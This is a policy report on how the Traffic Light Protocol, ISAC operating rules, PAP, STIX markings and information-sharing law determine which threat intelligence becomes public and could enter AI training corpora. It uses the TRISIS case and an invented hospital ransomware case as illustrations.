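# The Traffic Light Protocol, ISACs and which threat intelligence reaches public training data

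## What threat intelligence is and who gets to read it

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that security teams gather to help others defend themselves. Banks, power companies, government agencies and security firms produce it, mostly by investigating break-ins, and much of it never reaches the public. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels, running from RED to CLEAR, that a source uses to tell a recipient how widely they may share the information. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body for organizations in one sector, such as electricity or banking, to exchange threat intelligence. TLP labels, ISAC memberships and subscription contracts together determine who can read a piece of threat intelligence.

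Network defenders built this system for one another. It now also matters to developers who train language models on text from the open web and may want those models to learn less about carrying out attacks. These developers have less to do if security teams already keep dangerous material off the web. But security teams withhold material for several reasons, and the harm it could do to outsiders is only one of them.

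### One intrusion, from discovery to publication

In August 2017, malware turned up in the safety controllers of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers stop machinery when conditions become dangerous, and no known malware had targeted them before. According to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *ICS Summary for Week of January 26th*, the code was buggy, but it shut systems down intermittently and eventually stopped the whole plant. Dragos, a US industrial security company, came across the malware in mid-November and named it TRISIS, after Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers.

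An analyst can extract indicators and methods from such an attack. An indicator is a machine-readable trace of the attack, such as an IP address, a domain or a file hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents). Defenders load indicators into their tools, which raise an alarm on a match. Methods, also called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), are how the attackers operate. With TRISIS, the attackers first needed access to a machine that could communicate with the safety controller. They then ran a program, disguised as Triconex's log-analysis software, that replaced the controller's logic.

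An indicator stops being useful once the attacker recompiles the program or rents a new server, but attackers can use the same method for years. In a blog post on an earlier piece of malware, Dragos therefore told security teams that malicious behaviors mattered more than the indicators it had published. The UK Government's *Cyber-threat intelligence information sharing guide* (2021), written for the financial sector, reserves the word "intelligence" for information that someone has vetted and analyzed to answer a specific question. By that standard, a bare list of IP addresses is only information, though practitioners often use the two words interchangeably.

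Dragos told subscribers to its WorldView service about TRISIS as soon as it confirmed that the software was malicious. It then notified the US Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, the electricity sector's ISAC and various partners. It told customers and partners that it would publish nothing until the news came out some other way. That happened about a month after the discovery, and Dragos released *TRISIS Malware* (2017), whose pages are labeled TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR.

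Information about the same intrusion reached three groups of readers. WorldView is paid intelligence, which a company sells by subscription. The electricity ISAC received shared intelligence, which circulates within a trusted group. The December report is open intelligence, which anyone can read for free.

The circles can differ in what they receive as well as when. Six months before TRISIS, Dragos had analyzed CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware used in the December 2016 attack on a transmission substation in Kiev. The Slovakian antivirus firm ESET shared file hashes and part of its own analysis with Dragos on 8 June 2017, four days before it planned to publish. Dragos' customers received a shorter, more technical report than the public one, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, which the company said left out sensitive technical detail. The public report still describes the malware module by module, down to the network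 port the backdoor uses to reach its proxy, so an outsider could learn a great deal about how it worked.

Much of the threat intelligence shared within a closed group is restricted only until its author publishes it. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, is a group of security companies that pool their findings. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) reports that one member, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week and reads other members' research before publication through a program called Early Share.

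Some delays come more from unfinished work than from secrecy. On 29 December 2025, coordinated attacks hit wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, gave the public a malware analysis, indicators, detection rules and a list of the attackers' methods keyed to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of such methods. CERT Polska (2026) did not disclose until August 2026 that the attackers had also struck a second heat and power plant that December. The investigation took more than three months and uncovered a previously unobserved route of attack through a private mobile-data network. The team then presented it publicly at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

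Restrictions can also fail. In January 2018 the news site CyberScoop reported that somebody had accidentally released the TRISIS malware by uploading it to the file-scanning service VirusTotal. Dragos had spent a month deciding carefully what to say about the malware, but the code became public within a few weeks.

### Where the centers and the labels came from

ISACs go back to The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), dated 22 May. In it, President Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of critical infrastructure to set up a center that would gather, analyze, sanitize and share information about threats. He left its design to the private sector but suggested modeling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with technical expertise and no regulatory or police role. The directive describes a single center, but industry built one per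 sector. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* dates the earliest to 1999. By January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001), banking, telecommunications and electric power each had one, and nineteen technology companies were announcing a fourth.

An annex to the directive commissioned studies on what might go wrong. One was to cover ways of sharing information without disclosing it "to those who will misuse it." Another was to cover how to protect trade secrets, material disclosing vulnerabilities in private infrastructure, and "apparently innocuous information that, in the aggregate, it is unwise to disclose." The officials had power grids and pipelines in mind when they wrote that last phrase, but the same problem arises when anyone assembles billions of web pages into one collection, and labels on individual documents do little to solve it.

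Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC) devised the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s so that more sensitive information would be shared. Jack Straw, then Home Secretary, told Parliament in December 1999 that he had established the centre as a point of contact between government and private companies (Hansard, 1999). Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* dates the protocol to 1999, but that appears to be the date of the centre's founding.

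Other groups borrowed and adjusted the colors. *Information Sharing Traffic Light Protocol* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted the British text for Trusted Introducer, an accreditation scheme for incident response teams. This version, which predates the training of large language models on web text, let members share GREEN information with the wider security community but not post it on the web.

By the mid-2010s, the communities that had borrowed the protocol were interpreting the same color differently. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is a worldwide association of people who handle computer break-ins. It published a common version 1.0 on 31 August 2016, and TF-CSIRT, a forum of incident response teams, endorsed it as a way to resolve the conflicting interpretations. Version 2.0, published in August 2022, renamed WHITE as CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT for information that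 must stay inside the recipient's own organization. FIRST describes the protocol as a de facto international standard, regularly used by incident teams, sharing organizations, government agencies and private researchers.

### Crawlers and the public corpus

A public corpus is a large collection of text, gathered mostly from the open web, that developers use to train language models. Programs called crawlers collect the web text. A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, fetches each page, stores its text, and adds its links to the list, repeating this for billions of pages. The people who compile the corpus then remove menus and advertisements, discard duplicates, and filter the rest by language, quality or subject.

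A crawler collects pages that a server will send to any anonymous visitor, unless its operator chooses to honor a site's robots.txt file, in which the site's owner can ask crawlers to avoid some or all pages. Shared intelligence, such as the electricity ISAC's, and paid intelligence, such as WorldView, are mostly kept behind logins, in private mailing lists and in files that vendors send to customers, so they enter a corpus only if somebody reposts or leaks them. Open intelligence tends to enter several times because other sites host copies. The TRISIS report is on the website of the US Senate's energy committee, and the CRASHOVERRIDE report is in the National Security Archive at George Washington University. Crawlers could still collect both reports even if Dragos closed its own site to them.

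A page can carry a restrictive marking and still be public. The 1998 directive still opens with the words "FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY," but the copy that anyone can read online came from the Defense Department's own website. A program that processes a page with such a marking can't easily tell whether it was leaked or its release was authorized.

A developer might leave attack detail out of the training data because a model trained on explanations of how to break into systems can repeat them, adapt them to a new target and answer follow-up questions from someone who would have got stuck on the original document. Brown cites an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers already use AI for reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and generating malware. Filtering the training data is one way to lower that risk, and it has the advantage of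 acting before the model exists.

Filtering out such reports also has a drawback, because defenders learn from the same pages. The TRISIS report explains how the malware replaces a controller's logic. It also explains that the victim's plant had left a physical key on the controller in the "program" position, and that the "run" position would have blocked arbitrary changes to that logic. The report then compares several ways of separating safety systems from the rest of a plant's network. A filter that drops the report removes this defensive advice along with the description of the attack. It is uncertain how much this would improve safety, since a model can learn general programming skills from ordinary code, and a model with web access can look up the report when somebody asks.

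### Four reasons for holding something back

Security teams restrict intelligence because of harm to the victim or source, loss of detection, help to attackers, and commercial value.

The first reason a bank's lawyers will think of for restricting threat intelligence is harm to the victim or source. If a bank tells others how thieves got in, the press may find out. *Sharing Cyber Security Information* (Luiijf and Kernkamp, 2015), a Dutch guide to good practice, lists damage to reputation, liability, a fall in the share price and a class action as possible consequences. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2014) points out that even raw firewall logs can expose confidential information or reveal negligence. It also found that victims need not reveal very much. In tests on two months of logs covering 2 billion suspicious IP addresses,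 sharing only the attackers that two organizations had in common improved predictions of future attackers almost as much as sharing everything.

Loss of detection means that attackers learn somebody has seen them. If a blog post lists the servers that a gang is using, the gang can read it too and move to new servers, and alarms based on the old list will no longer detect it. In its CRASHOVERRIDE report, Dragos described this as a constant dilemma for the industry, because the public needs to know but publication gives adversaries feedback on how defenders detect and analyze them.

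The concern about help to attackers is that a text will teach someone to do something they could not do before, or to do it sooner. Working instructions for rewriting a safety controller's logic would be a clear example. In *Pipedream*, about a later set of tools for attacking industrial systems, Dragos explained that it never wants to be first to publish detailed technical findings because others can often turn them into weapons. The amount of help varies, though. Dragos called the TRISIS tradecraft a "blueprint" for other adversaries, but in the same report it judged the attack hard to repeat because every safety system is set up for its own plant, so each new target would take significant work.

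Commercial value is one reason to restrict sharing. A vendor that charges for a report does not want its customers to forward it, even if the report contains nothing of interest to an attacker. According to the UK Government guide, a recipient who passes on a vendor's intelligence without permission may face legal trouble and contractual penalties.

Information can be sensitive for one of these reasons and not the others. A list of the attackers' servers is sensitive while the servers are in use, but neither the list nor the victim's name shows anyone how to break in, so removing them from a training corpus would leave a model just as capable of helping an attacker. A clear account of a new method can help attackers even if it names no victim, weakens no one's detection, has no commercial value and is already on a public blog. The following sections sort their evidence by these four reasons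 because a training-data filter is meant to reduce only one of the hazards, help to attackers.

The sorting will sometimes be rough, since people usually have more than one motive and do not always state them. Dragos said that it kept TRISIS quiet to give infrastructure operators time to respond without public attention and to avoid sensational coverage. Such a delay also keeps technical details from imitators for a while and benefits a company that sells early warning. Any of these motives would explain telling subscribers first, then agencies and the ISAC, and the public last.

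## What the Traffic Light Protocol says

A Traffic Light Protocol label shows how far a recipient may share information, but not which of the four reasons the source had for restricting it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the three-page text of version 2.0, suggests when a source might choose each label, but the risk of helping attackers plays only a small part in those suggestions.

### The labels and their reasons

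TLP:RED information is for individual recipients only. If someone shares it in a meeting, the people present may not tell anyone else, including colleagues at their own company. FIRST suggests RED when nobody can act on the information effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organizations involved.

Recipients may share TLP:AMBER information with other members of their organization and its clients, but only those who need to know. Clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from the organization, including a national response team's constituents. FIRST suggests AMBER when recipients need support to act on the information and sharing it outside the organizations involved would put privacy, reputation or operations at risk. A source who wants to exclude clients uses TLP:AMBER+STRICT. FIRST treats this label as a variant of AMBER, so the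 standard officially has four labels.

Recipients can share TLP:GREEN information with peers and partner organizations in their community, but not through public channels. FIRST suggests using the label when the information would raise awareness in that community, and names no risk for GREEN. It defines a community as a group with common goals, practices and informal trust, which can be as large as all the security practitioners in a country. If the source does not define the community, recipients should assume it means the whole cybersecurity community, which has no membership list.

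Anyone may receive TLP:CLEAR information. A source may use CLEAR when the information carries "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse" and the source has followed the applicable rules for public release. FIRST mentions misuse nowhere else in version 2.0.

RED and AMBER are therefore mostly about harm to the victim or source. Loss of detection fits loosely under "operations", since it can disrupt the victim's response. Commercial value does not appear. Help to attackers matters only as a reason to avoid CLEAR, so a source with no other worry has no stated reason to use AMBER or RED and is left with GREEN, which allows sharing with a community of unknown size. This assumes that "the organizations involved" means the victim, the source and the parties to the exchange, which is the more natural reading. A broader reading could include every company that runs a vulnerable product, which would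 bring a dangerous technique under AMBER or RED.

Sources also apply the misuse test for CLEAR loosely. In its public TRISIS report, Dragos called the attackers' tradecraft a blueprint for other adversaries, yet it labeled the report TLP:WHITE, which had the same test.

Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from 2016, has one more reference to misuse than version 2.0. It let a source use RED when information might affect a party's privacy, reputation or operations "if misused," and version 2.0 drops those two words. The change is small, because both versions count harm to the same three interests and neither counts harm to a stranger whom somebody later attacks with the same method. Still, the older wording gave sources a reason to consider a hostile reader.

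Some organizations still use that wording. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes version 2.0 as current in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, but its table still ties RED to harm "if misused." FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC, also refers to misuse in its definition of RED in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. A bank and a software company may therefore have learned slightly different reasons for marking information RED.

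FIRST also removed version 1.0's recommendation to share RED information verbally or in person in most circumstances. Crawlers can't collect conversations, but under version 2.0 RED information may equally be shared in an email or a document, which somebody can later leak.

### What a label does not do

The source chooses the label, and nobody checks the choice. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells senders to decide whom they want to reach and then find the matching label. FIRST's reasons for using each label are only suggestions, since each begins with "Sources may use." A vendor can mark a report AMBER to protect its sales, and recipients can't tell from the label whether it was chosen for that reason or to protect a patient.

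CISA says that TLP is not legally binding and does not override legal obligations. In guidance to federal agencies, the White House promised that they would follow TLP markings on voluntarily shared information "when not in conflict with existing law or policy," according to TechRadar's *The US government has new laws on sharing data across departments*. FIRST writes that the labels are not a formal classification scheme and should not affect freedom of information laws. Recipients follow the labels mostly because a source may stop sharing with people who ignore them.

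TLP also doesn't cover licensing. It sets no limit on disclosing a report labeled CLEAR, "subject to standard copyright rules," so the author keeps the copyright. An AI developer therefore can't treat the label as a license to train on the report. Copyright law determines whether training needs a license at all.

FIRST also does not define how software should apply the labels when machines exchange indicators automatically. It leaves that to the designers of each exchange, as long as they comply with the standard. An organization's automated exchange can therefore use a different version of the protocol from the rest of the organization. HSToday's *CISA Upgrades to TLP 2.0* reported that CISA moved to version 2.0 in November 2022, but that its automated indicator feed would stay on version 1.0 until March 2023.

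A document must carry its TLP label in the header and footer of every page. The label must be written without a space and left untranslated, even when the rest of the text is in another language. This makes labels easy to search for, but a program that discarded every text containing "TLP:RED" would also discard FIRST's own public standard, which contains that string several times and carries TLP:CLEAR in its header. The program would have to distinguish documents that use the label to restrict their own sharing from those that only mention it. It would also miss any paragraph copied from a marked document without the header and footer.

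### How AMBER could turn into GREEN

Suppose a government agency sends an AMBER warning to a regional health network. The network may forward it to the clinics it protects, because they are its clients. One of the clinics pays an outside company to monitor its computers and wants to forward the warning to that company, still marked AMBER.

CISA's guide explains why the clinic should not. The AMBER label would let the security company tell its other clients too. Some of those clients provide security services themselves and could tell their own clients. Each step follows the rule, but after a few steps the warning has spread through the security community, which is the audience the GREEN label is meant for. In some of its worked cases, CISA therefore tells the first recipient to change the label to AMBER+STRICT when forwarding, so that the chain stops at the next organization. The clinic can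 still ask the agency for permission to involve its security company.

Authorities disagree about whether an organization may share AMBER information with its security contractor without the source's permission. CISA's guide requires permission. In its *Frequently asked questions*, ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, lets a recipient share the information with any type of contractor, as long as the contractor uses it only to protect that recipient and passes it to nobody else. ANSSI applies this reading only to information it produced itself, and follows FIRST's definitions for the rest. A French hospital may therefore have to treat an AMBER report from ANSSI differently from one from CISA.

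The meaning of "organization" causes a similar problem. FIRST says an organization can be as broad as all the members of an information sharing organization, which suggests that AMBER+STRICT could cover an entire ISAC. CISA rules this out. It says an ISAC's management may pass AMBER information to members if the source sent it to the group, but needs permission to pass on AMBER+STRICT information. Each ISAC's own rules determine how it applies the labels.

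### An invented hospital case

In a hypothetical attack, a ransomware gang logs in to a hospital's network with a stolen password, through a remote-access account that had no second login step. The gang makes the backup software erase its own copies, using a trick no one has described before, and then encrypts the patient records. Investigators find the address of a server the gang is still using. They write a detection rule (a pattern that security software can match against network activity) and a summary of how the attack worked. The hospital now has four things it could share.

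| Item | Label | Reason in the terms of TLP 2.0 | Help to another attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's name | RED | Risk to its privacy and reputation | Very little |
| The live server's address | AMBER | Others need it to check their networks, but a leak could disrupt the hospital's response | None |
| The detection rule | GREEN | Useful to defenders in general | Some, for testing whether malware escapes the rule |
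| The summary of the method | CLEAR or GREEN, depending on detail | Other hospitals should know; a detailed version could be misused | Potentially the most |

The label doesn't expire, even after the gang has abandoned the server and its address is harmless to publish. Recipients must keep treating the address as AMBER until the hospital gives permission to share it more widely, which a busy hospital may never do.

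The summary is the difficult item to label. A short version would qualify for CLEAR. It would explain that the gang used a stolen password, that a second login step would probably have stopped it, and that hospitals should keep a backup copy offline. A long version would give the backup trick step by step, and other gangs could reuse it against every hospital with the same software. The long version therefore fails the misuse test for CLEAR, but the stated reasons for AMBER and RED don't fit either, because it doesn't name a victim or endanger an ongoing investigation. The hospital could still mark it AMBER, since FIRST's reasons are only suggestions, or mark it GREEN with a note limiting the community to hospital security teams. Either would work, but the hospital would have to think of it without guidance from the definitions.

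These labels would be a poor filter for AI training data. A developer who dropped everything marked RED or AMBER would remove the hospital's name and the server's address, but would keep the backup trick if the hospital had followed the stated reasons literally and the text had then reached the web.

### Whether training a model counts as sharing

FIRST designed the protocol for sharing between people. Version 2.0 has no rule on AI training, but its wording still settles some cases. The label definitions limit sharing or disclosure, not what a recipient does with the information in private. Version 1.0 stated that TLP was not designed to handle "restrictions on action or instrumentation of information." Version 2.0 omits that phrase but adds no rule about use. CISA also distinguishes use from sharing. It allows a team with AMBER+STRICT information to use it to protect outside organizations,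 provided the team does not share the document with them.

On this reading, a hospital may train a model on AMBER reports if it does so on its own computers and for its own security staff, because that counts as use. The hospital would have to keep other employees away from the model, because AMBER information may be shared only with people who need to know it, even inside one organization. If a receptionist could get the contents of the reports by asking the model, the hospital would have disclosed them to the receptionist. RED is stricter still, since any colleague who got the information out of the model would become a new recipient.

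Sending the reports to an outside company for training counts as sharing because another organization then holds the text, whatever it does with it. CISA requires permission even for sharing with a company that the hospital pays to defend its network, and a developer of general-purpose models has a weaker case for needing the information. ANSSI's rule for contractors is more relaxed, but it covers only work to protect the recipient's own systems, so it would not permit sharing with the developer either.

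Public release of a trained model is harder to classify. FIRST's limits apply to information, so sharing an accurate paraphrase of a document breaks them just as sharing a copy does. Releasing a model publishes its parameters rather than the documents it was trained on, so whether the release breaks the limits depends on what users can get the model to reproduce. Models do sometimes reproduce training text. *CTIGuardian* (2025), a framework for reducing privacy leakage from models fine-tuned on specialized text, cites several papers on extracting training data from language models.

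A model that gains general skill from AMBER reports is comparable to a human analyst who takes improved judgment to their next employer, which few people would regard as a breach. But an analyst who repeated a report's contents to a stranger would break the label. Anyone can question a public model, and the hospital can't reliably know before release how much of a report users will be able to recover, so the reading that best fits the text is that it should ask the source first.

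A leaked AMBER report raises a different problem if a developer's crawler picks it up. The standard places duties on recipients, and CISA assumes that source and recipient have agreed to protect the information, but the developer has made no such agreement. Whoever posted the report broke the label's restrictions, though the wording leaves it unclear whether the developer breaks them again by training on it. The label at least gives the developer notice that the source did not want the text made public.

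FIRST lets sources specify "additional sharing restrictions" and requires recipients to follow them. A ban on AI training is strictly a restriction on use rather than sharing, but CISA seems to take a broader view. One of its sample notes lets recipients share information with their security providers but forbids the providers to use it for other clients. By that example, a source could add "not for training AI models" next to a label, and the note would bind recipients about as firmly as the label does.

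### Rules about use

Some security teams wanted to control more than who reads a text. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) defines a machine-readable policy that a source can attach to its information. The policy's fields, which include TLP, cover handling (whether recipients must encrypt the information when they retransmit it), action, sharing and licensing.

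The action field has five settings. The strictest says recipients should use the information only for internal informational purposes. The second requires them to contact the source before acting. The third allows actions that are visible only on the recipient's own network, such as searching its logs. The fourth also allows indirect actions outside the network that the attacker should not notice, and the fifth allows any action. Another field sets whether recipients may notify a victim, and another sets whether they must, may or must not name the source when they pass the information on.

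A policy can also have start and end dates, so a source can attach one policy that keeps information secret until a certain day and another that releases it afterward. The hospital could have done this with the server's address. If the two periods overlap, recipients must apply a default policy that treats the information as RED, forbids resale and permits only actions within their own network. By contrast, CISA says listeners should assume CLEAR if a speaker gives no label.

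The framework does not mention training, but two of its fields are relevant to it. If one field limits an organization to internally visible actions, the organization could probably train a model for its own staff, but publishing a model that revealed the information would be visible to third parties. The licensing field controls whether recipients may resell the information unmodified or in an equivalent format, such as a list converted from one file type to another. MacDonald and colleagues add that a ban on resale does not stop recipients from deriving their own information and selling that. A company that sold access to a model trained on a purchased feed could argue that the model is derived information, but the argument would fail if customers could extract the feed from the model. The policy itself is not a legal agreement, but a source who wants certainty can use another field to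 link to a license with its own terms.

The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) covers less. It developed around MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat intelligence, and uses the same colors as TLP for a different purpose. According to *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (Kamienski, 2022), a PAP color indicates how much a recipient may risk the attacker noticing the defenders' work. For example, if a company blocks the ransomware gang's server, the gang may see its connections fail and conclude that someone has found the server.

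ANSSI has published detailed answers on what each color permits, and the main ones are these.

| Action with the information | PAP:CLEAR | PAP:GREEN | PAP:AMBER | PAP:RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search an offline copy of a public database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the organization's live systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look it up in a search engine or online database | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
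| Submit it to an online analysis service that can share it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Block it at the firewall | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A source can combine the two protocols. The hospital might mark the server's address TLP:AMBER and PAP:AMBER, so that other organizations and their clients could search for connections to the server but not block it while investigators were watching. The hospital would need the PAP label because the TLP label does not restrict blocking.

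PAP also comes closest to addressing whether an analyst may paste a restricted report into an online chatbot. ANSSI forbids submitting PAP:AMBER information to online services, such as VirusTotal, that can share it or the results of their analysis. It also warns users of public databases to check that their subscription prohibits the provider from sharing their searches. By analogy, analysts could not use a chatbot whose provider keeps conversations and trains on them, but might be able to use one whose contract rules that out. The analogy is imperfect, because ANSSI does not discuss chatbots and its concern is that the attacker will find out.

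PAP:WHITE and PAP:GREEN are hard to tell apart in practice. A user on GitHub asked how they differ, because the definition of GREEN listed what it allowed but nothing that it prohibited. ANSSI's table gives identical answers for the two least restrictive colors. People also need software that follows the colors' restrictions. In another GitHub request, a user asked that MISP never look up PAP:RED items automatically when someone hovers over them. Such a lookup could send the attacker's address to an outside service before the analyst had decided anything.

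These fields match three of the four reasons for restriction. PAP and the action settings address loss of detection, the rules on naming and notification protect victims and sources, and the resale field protects commercial value. Neither scheme has a field for how much a text would help an attacker. A source can restrict a dangerous technique by choosing a strict color, but a program cannot determine from the color that danger was the reason.

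### Markings inside the data

Machines exchange much threat intelligence in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that the standards body OASIS maintains. A STIX file consists of small records, such as one for an indicator and one for the group behind it, and each record can point to a marking that restricts it. A marking can also apply to a single field. In OASIS's *Using Granular Markings*, an imaginary bank shares an indicator for a fake email address. The bank uses GREEN for the pattern that matches the address, AMBER for a tag showing that the indicator helps identify the culprit, and RED for a description that names the culprit. The hospital could divide its own findings this way instead of sending four separate messages.

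STIX has been slow to follow changes in TLP. According to OASIS's *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0*, version 2.1 of the format predates AMBER+STRICT, and CISA asked MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, to find a way to express the new labels. A later extension for FIRST's Information Exchange Policy, OASIS's *STIX 2.1 IEP2.0 marking definition*, still accepts only red, amber, green and white. STIX also prevents users from altering its TLP markings. One practitioner objected on an OASIS mailing list that users therefore couldn't name the people allowed to receive AMBER or RED information, and that naming them would also have helped to trace leaks.

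The "statement" marking, a free-text field, is the most useful feature for a ban on training. In OASIS's *Using Marking Definitions*, an imaginary company attaches a copyright notice to an indicator that it has also marked AMBER, and OASIS notes that the field can also hold terms of use. A source could use it to forbid training a model on the record. But each source would phrase the ban differently, and a program that assembles training data would have to interpret every version. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has addressed this inconsistent wording for content in general with a draft vocabulary that includes a category for AI training. TLP, PAP and the Information Exchange Policy have no such category.

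## Rules of the sharing centers and the laws behind them

ISAC members sign a contract, which TLP alone does not require. The contract covers matters that the labels leave open, including who may join and what members may use the information for. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, are public and detailed enough to trace how a report gets from one bank to the rest of the financial sector.

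### A report's path through FS-ISAC

If thieves break into a bank through an unpublished flaw in its payment software, the bank can report the break-in as a member only if FS-ISAC has already vetted the bank. The center admits regulated financial firms and the industry's trade associations as full members, and gives their staff personal accounts with a second login step. Regulators' staff can use the members' channels only if they are authorized and need the information for a purpose such as protecting the regulator's own network. Companies that sell security products can join as a separate class, but they can't open SHARE, the application that holds the center's alerts and reports. The rules don't give reasons for these restrictions, but a bank would probably say less about its own failures if its regulator or a security vendor could read its reports.

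The bank submits its report through SHARE, by email or on the center's chat platform. FS-ISAC's list of things to submit includes non-public vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them, so the center asks for some of the material that would help an attacker most. Other banks need it to check their own systems. Members use the chat to discuss news that anyone can find online, which doesn't count as a submission unless they can tie it to events at their own firm.

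Software then confirms the sender, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial subscription services. Analysts assess the submission and prepare an alert, which omits the bank's name unless the bank has explicitly agreed to let FS-ISAC use it. Omitting the name protects the bank less if only a handful of firms run that payment software, because their staff could guess which bank sent the report.

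The bank chooses the TLP color for its report. If it forgets, the report is treated as AMBER, and Health-ISAC's *Code of Conduct* sets the same default for the health sector. An AMBER label at these two centers may therefore mean only that the sender didn't choose a color.

SHARE sends the alert to preset groups, which can depend on a member's region, interests or membership tier. Members can also pay for a feed that delivers the indicators directly to their security tools, though the dues for some tiers cover it. A US community bank or credit union with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only intelligence that FS-ISAC considers critical to the sector. FS-ISAC shares a member's information with government agencies only if the member explicitly permits it, and even then leaves out the member's name.

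CISA and ANSSI disagree about sharing with contractors. Under FS-ISAC's own rules, a bank may pass an AMBER alert to a service provider without asking the source, as long as the provider helps reduce risks to that bank and is contractually bound to keep the alert confidential.

The rules describe no routine step for turning an alert into a public document. They also restrict how members use information, while TLP restricts only sharing. Recipients may use or copy confidential information only to perform their duties, to comply with the law, or to reduce risk in their own organizations. As under TLP, a bank could probably train a model on the alerts for its own security team, but could not give them to an outside developer. The restrictions on sharing AMBER and RED information still apply after a bank leaves the center. Disputes between FS-ISAC and a member go to arbitration, and neither side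 may disclose the arbitration's existence without the other's written consent. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out how often members break the rules.

### What the centers publish and what they keep for members

Health-ISAC and WaterISAC, the water sector's center, also restrict who can join. Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions* limit membership to organizations and base the fee on annual revenue and nonprofit status. WaterISAC applicants must work in management, security or emergency response, be based in one of six countries, and work for a water utility, a relevant government agency or certain other types of organization. WaterISAC offers a 60-day free trial that needs no credit card, so money is not the main barrier to joining.

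The centers' websites give a rough picture of what lies on each side of the login.

| Center | On public pages | For members |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Operating rules and label definitions | Alerts and analysis in SHARE, chat, automated feeds, a guide on how to submit reports |
| Health-ISAC | Membership terms, code of conduct, a version of its guide to information sharing | The full guide, alerts sent before public release, targeted alerts, vulnerability bulletins, daily headlines |
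| WaterISAC | Posts labeled CLEAR, including roundups of CISA advisories and a quarterly bulletin with the Environmental Protection Agency | Other security alerts, training, a portal area for US persons |

Health-ISAC's *Information Sharing Best Practices* (2023) exists in two versions. The public copy is labeled TLP:WHITE and includes a note with instructions for members to download the full version from the center's portal. The guide covers how hospitals should share information, which would be of little use to someone trying to break into one. The full version may be restricted because it contains members' examples, or it may simply be a benefit of membership.

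Some members-only material is plainly harmless. Health-ISAC lists daily cyber headlines among the products for its paying members, next to alerts that it sends before the public hears of a threat. A good deal of what the centers publish openly is also available elsewhere. In January 2025, for example, WaterISAC posted a roundup of CISA's advisories on industrial control systems. A crawler limited to these public pages would collect descriptions of how the centers work and the government warnings they pass on, but little about their members' break-ins.

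WaterISAC's label guidelines come closer than FIRST's to covering dangerous techniques. WaterISAC applies AMBER when there is some risk to privacy, reputation or operations, whether for a single utility or "the sector at large". A report on a new way to take over a common pump controller would fit this definition even if it named no victim. But members are not allowed to share AMBER information with utilities that haven't joined, which might run the same controller. WaterISAC's *US Eyes Only* rules explicitly let members share the contents of the portal's US-only area with outside US persons when there is an imminent threat to public health and safety.

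Rules meant to protect members can also remove the clues that a filter would need. REN-ISAC (2023), the center for universities and research networks, tells members to remove its name, the mailing list's name and other members' names before passing information on, unless it says otherwise. If somebody later posts the information on a website, a filter that searches for the center's name will miss it.

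Some centers' rules address the fear of competitors. The *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) of CI-ISAC, an Australian center for critical infrastructure, forbid participants from using anything they obtain through the center to gain a competitive advantage. Even the rules of FS-ISAC's separate forum for central banks and regulators promise that anonymous submissions "will pose no competitive threat." Both provisions protect the company or institution that admits to a problem, and neither concerns attackers.

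### The Cyber Threat Alliance and early access

In the Cyber Threat Alliance's Early Share program, research stays restricted only until its author publishes it. Brown writes that members' posts can explain how an attack works and describe the attackers' techniques, which a list of indicators can't. Other members can study the research and compare it with their own observations before it is published. Sharing is voluntary, and Brown doesn't say how far in advance members get the research.

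This arrangement suits companies that compete with one another. The author still gets the credit for publishing first, and the other members get time to investigate. Defenders also get some time before attackers can read that someone has noticed them. If publishing would help attackers, that would also justify the delay, but only if defenders can use the time to protect their customers.

None of this does much to keep the research out of a public corpus. Once the author publishes the article, a crawler can collect it, and a model trained a few months later can learn from it. An AMBER alert from an ISAC has no planned release date and may never reach the web. Estimates of how much intelligence is "closed" should therefore separate material awaiting publication from material that nobody intends to publish. Brown doesn't say whether the indicators that members exchange each week eventually become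 public.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US organizations legal protection for these exchanges. It applies to defensive measures and to cyber threat indicators, a broad term. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives the discovery of a new technique as a possible example of an indicator under the government's own sharing program. The Act's text on govinfo also shows that Congress wanted federal agencies to build on existing ISACs as far as practicable.

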